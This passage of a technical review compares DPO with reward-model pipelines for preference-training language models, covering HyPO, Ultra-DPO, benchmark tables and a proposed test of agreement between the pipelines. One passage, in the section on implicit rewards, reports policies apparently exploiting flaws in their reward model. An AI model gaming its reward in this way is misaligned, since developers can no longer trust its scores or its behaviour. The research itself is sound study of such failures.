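Moving probability to unseen responses can also help. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, two features describe three responses: A has only the first feature, C has only the second, and B has half of each. The reference policy chooses each response a third of the time. Suppose the data compare only A and B, 73% of people prefer B, and β is 1. DPO learns to favour the second feature and ends with probabilities of about 0.09 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.67 for C. The preferred response B has become less likely, as often happens in DPO training, but only because probability has moved to C. If people do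 like the second feature, this shift is an improvement. A reward model with the same two features would make the same extrapolation and could be wrong in the same way.

### Training on the policy's own responses

One remedy is Song and colleagues' *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss but adds a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, estimated from responses the policy generates during training. It needs no reward model or new labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the summarisation task, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still below published results for PPO.

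He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, want the new responses to supply a training signal too. They describe DPO as learning from real human labels on a fixed set of responses, which may look less and less like what the policy writes. The reward-model pipeline learns from the policy's current responses, but the labels are a reward model's guesses, which become less reliable as the responses move away from the data. Their own experiments bear this contrast out only in part. Machine-learning researchers call a method semi-supervised when it combines a labelled dataset with guessed labels on unlabelled cases, and Ultra-DPO does this by maximising

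J_DPO(π) + λ · E[s(x, y) − β₂ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Here J_DPO is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, computed on the human pairs with β₁ as its β. The second part averages over the policy's own responses. The score s(x, y) is the implicit reward, β₁ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which each update treats as a fixed number, as if a separate reward model had supplied it. The weight λ sets how much these guessed labels count. He and colleagues derive this objective from one that includes a separate reward model, by assuming that λ is small and replacing the reward model with the implicit reward. In practice they also subtract the average score of several responses to the same prompt, which makes training more stable.

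The score and the penalty contain the same log-ratio, so they partly cancel. The second part pushes the policy to increase its KL divergence from the reference policy, with strength λ(β₁ − β₂). If β₁ is larger than β₂, training rewards the policy for moving further in directions it has already taken. If β₂ is larger, the second part is a KL penalty, and the method is essentially HyPO.

The two papers recommend opposite signs. In He and colleagues' experiments, the policy stayed too close to the reference policy and won less often when β₂ was at least as large as β₁. Lowering β₂ helped until it approached zero, when the divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell. Song and colleagues found that a penalty improved on DPO. Both results could be right if DPO moved the policy too far in one set of experiments and not far enough in the other.

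He and colleagues used Ultra-DPO, with β₁ larger than β₂, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogues. GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's responses better than the starting model's 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for DPO and 84.6% for the best of four reinforcement-learning methods. Ultra-DPO did better with half of the human labels than every other method did with all of them. The implicit reward's accuracy stopped improving at about half of the data, while the quality of the responses kept rising. This fits the idea that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. But Ultra-DPO has no separate reward model, so its success isn't explained by Swamy and colleagues' account, in which a simple reward narrows the search.

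Ultra-DPO doesn't solve the problem of unseen responses by itself. If the reference policy in Xu and colleagues' example gave C a tiny probability instead of zero, C would have by far the highest log-ratio under the faulty DPO policy, and the extra term would favour it further. As He and colleagues acknowledge, Ultra-DPO can't make up for preference data that are too sparse, and it inherits the weakness Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards.

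### The same gap in treatment data

Ana and Ben have a similar problem when some kinds of patient rarely get the drug. If only 1 in 100 frail patients in the records got it, a rule that treats all frail patients makes treatment 100 times as likely as it was. This ratio appears in Song and colleagues' coverage condition, and it is also the weight on each treated frail patient in an inverse-propensity score.

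If no frail patient got the drug, Ben's inverse-propensity estimate gives treating them a score of zero. Suppose their average health score without the drug is 0.5. His rule then withholds the drug, because 0.5 is higher than zero. If the hospital had recorded the same outcomes on a scale where they average −0.5, his rule would give the drug. The data contain no evidence about the drug's effect on these patients, so the decision depends on the arbitrary placement of zero on the scale. DPO's loss likewise provides no information about C, so C's probability depends on how the network extrapolates and when training stops. Ana's regression predicts the drug's effect on frail patients from its effect on healthier ones, just as a reward model predicts the score of an unfamiliar response from the scores of familiar ones. Either prediction may be good or badly wrong.

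Gaps in the data are easier to find in medicine, where a hospital can check which kinds of patient never got the drug and keep to usual care for them. A preference dataset lacks almost every possible response, so a developer can't list the exceptions. A KL penalty on the policy's own responses serves a similar purpose automatically, by discouraging the policy from favouring responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Developers can fill the gaps more easily, though, because they can have the policy write the missing responses and pay people to compare them, while a hospital would have to run another trial.

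## What experiments on shared preference data show

An experiment can isolate the effect of the pipeline only if both pipelines start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, and the policies compared are equally far from the reference policy. Many comparisons don't meet at least one of these conditions, which helps explain why their results conflict.

### The early contests

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported an experiment in which DPO beat a reward-model pipeline that used PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to a weak reward model, fine-tuned from GPT-2 Large for only three passes through the data.

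Xu and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. They had GPT-4 compare PPO and DPO responses on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. PPO won 42% of the comparisons and DPO won 30%, with the rest tied. Zeng and colleagues cite this result in their tutorial and conclude that reinforcement learning seems necessary to get the most out of language models. Ivison and colleagues ran experiments with the Tülu 2 family of open models, also in 2024, and found that PPO could beat DPO when the reward model was good.

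The quality of the reward model may determine which method performs better, which would reconcile these results. But the studies also used different models, datasets and settings, so they can't establish this.

### Different winners on different datasets

He and colleagues tested Ultra-DPO against five baselines: DPO and four reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DAPO). On HH-RLHF, every method started from the same Qwen model, which had first learned to imitate the preferred responses. The reinforcement-learning algorithms used a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that predicts rewards, whereas the other three compare each response with others to the same prompt. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback and ran a smaller version on HelpSteer3 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

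In the table, a win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's response over the starting model's. The Skywork score comes from a separate reward model that none of the methods used in training.

| Method | HH-RLHF: win rate | HH-RLHF: Skywork score | UltraFeedback: win rate | HelpSteer3: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.56 | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.84 | 72.5% | – |
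| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.59 | 69.2% | 63.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.15 | 74.2% | 62.6% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 8.99 | 69.6% | – |

On HH-RLHF, DPO ranks second according to GPT-5.2 but last according to the Skywork score. The rankings may differ because policies trained against one reward model do well on another that shares its biases, or because GPT-5.2 has biases that favour DPO. GRPO leads DPO by 5 points on UltraFeedback but trails it by 3 on HelpSteer3. He and colleagues conclude that neither family of methods is consistently better. Some of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. Across three random seeds on HH-RLHF, the win rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for GRPO and 3.0 for PPO.

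Methods trained on the same data needed different amounts of compute. In He and colleagues' comparison on HH-RLHF, DPO took 18.7 GPU-hours, GRPO 30.6 and PPO 58.1. The totals for GRPO and PPO include 12.5 hours for training the reward model.

### How far the policy has moved

A single score for each method does not show how far its policy has moved from the reference policy. He et al. therefore varied the KL penalty for DPO and GRPO on HH-RLHF and evaluated both methods over a range of KL divergences.

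As DPO's policy moved further from the reference policy, its implicit reward predicted held-out human preferences more accurately, but its win rate rose, peaked and then fell. Under GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested. DPO had the higher win rate when both policies were still close to the reference policy and had diverged from it by similar amounts. A comparison at a small divergence would therefore favour DPO, while one that let DPO run well past its peak might favour GRPO.

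DPO's decline resembles Ana's problem in the three-group trial, where the line that best fitted the effects led to a worse rule. Ana's line was too simple to match the effects, but DPO's decline may have a different cause. Its accuracy is measured on recorded responses and its win rate on responses the policy writes itself, so poor coverage could produce the same pattern even with a flexible enough model.

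DPO's early lead is harder to explain. With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, the reward-model pipeline would earn the highest possible reward at any given divergence. He et al. suggest that DPO benefits from learning directly from human labels, which could explain the lead if the reward model distorted those labels. GRPO may also have failed to find the best policy for its reward. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

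Swamy and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries controls the optimiser more tightly, since both arms used DPO with the same settings and number of training steps. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds and tuned ordinary DPO until it scored well above the results in earlier papers. The arm with a separate reward model kept its advantage when they scored the policies by a training objective instead of GPT-4o's judgement.

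However, the result depended on where the pairs came from. In the test where the starting model had written all the summaries, training that model with a reward model gave about the same win rate as ordinary DPO. The paper calls this unsurprising, because the reward model was scoring the same kind of summaries that already had labels. Results improved only in a round that started from the DPO policy. A reward model may therefore help most when the policy's responses differ from the recorded ones.

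### Weakening one model at a time

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions about misspecification on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which of two responses is better and which is safer. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward, so they could score any response. They started all runs from the same model, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, and repeated each experiment with three seeds.

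To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layers on the dataset's safety labels. The strong reward model was the true reward itself. They compared the reward-model pipeline with online DPO:

| Reward model | Policy | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Pipeline, increasingly so with larger rewards |
| Strong | Weak | Pipeline |
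| Weak | Strong | Online DPO |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO |

The pattern matches the theory, but the tests with a weak reward model don't compare two ways of using the same preferences. Online DPO received labels calculated from the true reward throughout, while the pipeline relied on a restricted model of safety labels from another source. Those labels may also be based on a different definition of safety from the one used in the true reward. DPO's advantage in these tests shows that better information helps, but not whether DPO can learn more from the same pairs.

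The tests with a strong reward model are fairer because both methods had access to the true reward. The methods are also more similar than you would expect from their names. For stability, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a regression that adjusts the policy until the gaps in its implicit reward match the gaps in true reward. Online DPO learns from the same kind of fresh pairs, so the main difference, as described earlier, is that online DPO measures errors in probability instead of reward.

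This explains why the size of the rewards matters. Shi and colleagues multiplied the true rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4. A response that is 3 points better than another before scaling is then preferred 77%, 95% or 99.999% of the time. At the largest scale, the true gap is 12 points, but a policy with an implicit gap of 8 already predicts a preference of 99.97%. Widening the gap further would then barely reduce DPO's loss, while the regression still has an error of 4 points. The pipeline's advantage became clear as the rewards grew, even though neither model had been deliberately weakened.

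### A baseline that only looks like a reward model

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) report that the ranking of methods changes with the model family. They mainly aim to infer a reward from example responses, and they include DPO and a method called "direct reward" as baselines. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 example responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, half for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. The win rates exclude cases where its verdict changed when the two responses swapped places.

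| Starting point | Further training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Original model | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Model that imitates the examples | None | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Model that imitates the examples | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Model that imitates the examples | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

When training starts from the original models, direct reward beats DPO with both Qwen and Gemma. After imitation training, DPO wins with Qwen, while direct reward still wins with Gemma. Counting each excluded case as half a win narrows these two gaps but doesn't change which method is ahead.

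Direct reward used a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, to rate each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and GRPO trained the policy to raise the average of the two ratings. It isn't a reward-model pipeline in the sense used here, because the reward wasn't fitted to preference pairs. DPO trained the policy to prefer GPT-5.1's responses to saved responses from Qwen. The two methods therefore used different standards for a good response and shared no preference data.

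The reversal is also weak evidence about DPO, which added a similar amount to both imitation-trained models, 3 points for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. Direct reward took 5 points away from Qwen and added 26 to Gemma. One possible reason is that imitating GPT-5.1 had already helped Qwen a great deal, so optimising for high ratings undid some of the benefit, whereas Gemma had gained almost nothing from imitation. The Gemma policy may also have earned high ratings more easily because the rater came from its own model family. The two methods' settings also differed, with DPO trained for 250 steps with β at 0.5 and direct reward for 1,250 steps with β at 0.01.

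### Are implicit rewards worse?

A narrower test compares how well DPO's implicit reward and a separately trained reward model rank responses, without evaluating the final policies. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters on a range of datasets and found that the implicit reward consistently did worse.

Razin and colleagues confirmed the gap in a more tightly controlled comparison in 2025. Their implicit and explicit reward models used the same language model, data and loss, and differed only in how they computed the reward. The implicit models tended to generalise worse, especially to responses unlike the training data, as Razin and colleagues' explanation about specific tokens predicts.

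Shi and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs supports the same conclusion, because reward models outperformed DPO as the sample shrank. They got this result on PKU-SafeRLHF with both the "better" and the "safer" labels, keeping 2,000 examples for evaluation. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs, so DPO's weaker results on new pairs don't come from a failure to fit the data. The settings were the same except in one case, where the reward model needed twice as many passes through the data to fit it well.

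*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, gives a more recent but less controlled comparison. The implicit reward of a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO scored 55.4 on average, while three explicit reward models scored 61.9, 64.7 and 70.0. The explicit models came from other developers, so differences in training data may explain much of the gap.

Testing on recorded pairs may also overstate how accurately an implicit reward ranks the policy's own responses. At five points during training, He and colleagues had the current policy write two responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and checked whether the implicit reward and GPT-5.2 ranked the same one higher. Agreement fell from 60.3% early in training to 54.6% at the end; chance agreement is 50%. Part of this fall could come from harder comparisons, since a policy that has settled on one way of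 answering may write two responses of nearly equal quality.

If implicit rewards are worse, DPO should lose more consistently than it does. Shi and colleagues argue that each pipeline produces the best available policy for its own reward, so the better reward should usually lead to the better policy. This argument assumes exact optimisation, but in practice the reward-model pipeline can lose some of its advantage in the second stage, when it optimises the policy.

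Another measurement by He and colleagues suggests that this does happen. They calculated log-ratios for policies trained by reinforcement learning and by online preference methods, and used them to predict held-out human preferences, as if they were implicit rewards. When the policies had moved far from the reference policy, these predictions were right less than half the time. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies were exploiting flaws in the reward model.

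It is also possible that the policy generates good responses even though its log-ratios rank the recorded ones badly. If the second stage were exact, the log-ratios would rank every recorded pair as the reward model does. An accuracy below 50% therefore means that training ended far from the exact solution, unless the reward model itself misranks most held-out pairs. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy generates. If these rarely resemble the recorded responses, the probabilities of the recorded ones change only as a side effect.

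### Equal scores don't mean the same responses

The comparisons so far report averages, which can't show whether two policies favour the same responses. On HH-RLHF, DPO had a win rate of 84.3% and RLOO 84.6%. The two might fail on almost the same prompts, or on entirely different ones, in which case only one of them would win on about 31% of prompts. Even when both win, one policy might give a short, cautious answer and the other a long, detailed one.

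Bouvier and colleagues had each rule's decision for every patient, so they could measure agreement between the rules as well as their value. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that does the same for DPO and a reward-model pipeline, although a single search could easily have missed one. The closest result is the agreement between implicit rewards and GPT-5.2, but that compares one pipeline with an outside judge.

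### A proposed test of agreement

To fill this gap, researchers could use one fine-tuned model as the starting point and reference policy for both pipelines, and train both on the same preference pairs. The separate reward model would be the same network with an extra layer that outputs a score. They would train with several values of β, then compare policies with equal KL divergence from the reference policy, measured on each policy's own responses to held-out prompts. Since He and colleagues' ranking depended on the divergence, the test needs at least one small divergence and one beyond the point where DPO's win rate peaks.

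For each of 2,000 new prompts, the researchers would fix a list of 16 candidate responses before the main training runs. Some would come from the reference policy and the rest from a trial run of each pipeline. Every model would then choose from the same list:

| Chooser | Chosen candidate |
|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Highest score |
| DPO's implicit reward | Highest log-ratio of the DPO policy to the reference policy |
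| Reward-model pipeline's final policy | Highest probability |
| DPO's final policy | Highest probability |
| Reference policy, as a control | Highest probability |

*Top-choice agreement* is the share of prompts for which two choosers pick the same candidate. Two random choosers would agree on 1 prompt in 16, or about 6%.

The control matters because both final policies inherit the reference policy's tendencies. Response length also strongly affects log-probability, and this effect could outweigh anything the policies learned from preferences. If both policies pick the shortest candidate, their agreement is as uninformative as agreement between two treatment rules that treat nearly everyone. Using candidates of similar length would reduce the problem. The researchers could also report agreement separately for prompts where at least one final policy chooses differently from the reference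 policy.

If the separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward score different candidates highest, the two pipelines already differ in what they have learned from the preferences. If the same candidates score highest under both rewards but the final policies differ, the second stage may have optimised imperfectly, or the rewards may rank the candidates alike but differ in scale. Comparing the reward model's ranking with the ranking given by the log-ratios of the policy trained against it would help distinguish these explanations, because exact optimisation would make the two rankings identical.

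#### Separating the pipeline from the noise

Each pipeline would run with at least five random seeds. This gives 25 comparisons between a DPO run and a reward-model run, and 10 comparisons between runs of each pipeline. The earlier calculation for two treatments extends to a list of candidates. For a given prompt, let aₖ be the share of reward-model runs that choose candidate k, and bₖ the share of DPO runs that do so. Over many runs, the disagreement between pipelines minus the average disagreement within them is

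½ Σ (aₖ − bₖ)².

With only two candidates, this reduces to the earlier (a − b)².

Changing the seed captures only the randomness of training. A second version of the test would also redraw the preference pairs for each run. Comparisons between pipelines, like those within each pipeline, should then use runs with different draws. Otherwise, the quirks of a shared draw would make the pipelines look more alike than they are.

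#### Weighing the disagreements

The two pipelines would sometimes choose different but equally good responses. To find out which disagreements matter, the researchers could score both responses with an independent reward model fitted to other data. The average absolute difference in score would show how much the disagreements matter for individual prompts, and the average signed difference would show whether one pipeline chooses better responses overall. If the absolute difference is large and the signed difference is close to zero, each pipeline does much better on some prompts and much worse on others, like the two rules that each missed 200 patients who would have benefited.

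*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used a Skywork reward model to score five responses to each of 3,854 prompts. The median gap between the best and worst response was 17.9 points, so a disagreement worth half a point would be minor. For 11.5% of prompts, at least two responses had the same score, partly because the reward model ran at low numerical precision. The proposed test should use higher precision and give no weight to any remaining ties.

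An independent reward model may still share biases with the one in the pipeline, and this might be true of the Skywork scores on HH-RLHF. People should therefore judge a random sample of the disagreements and some of those with the largest score gaps. They should also compare fresh responses from the two final policies, because a fixed list shows only which of its candidates a policy favours, and the policy might never write any of them.
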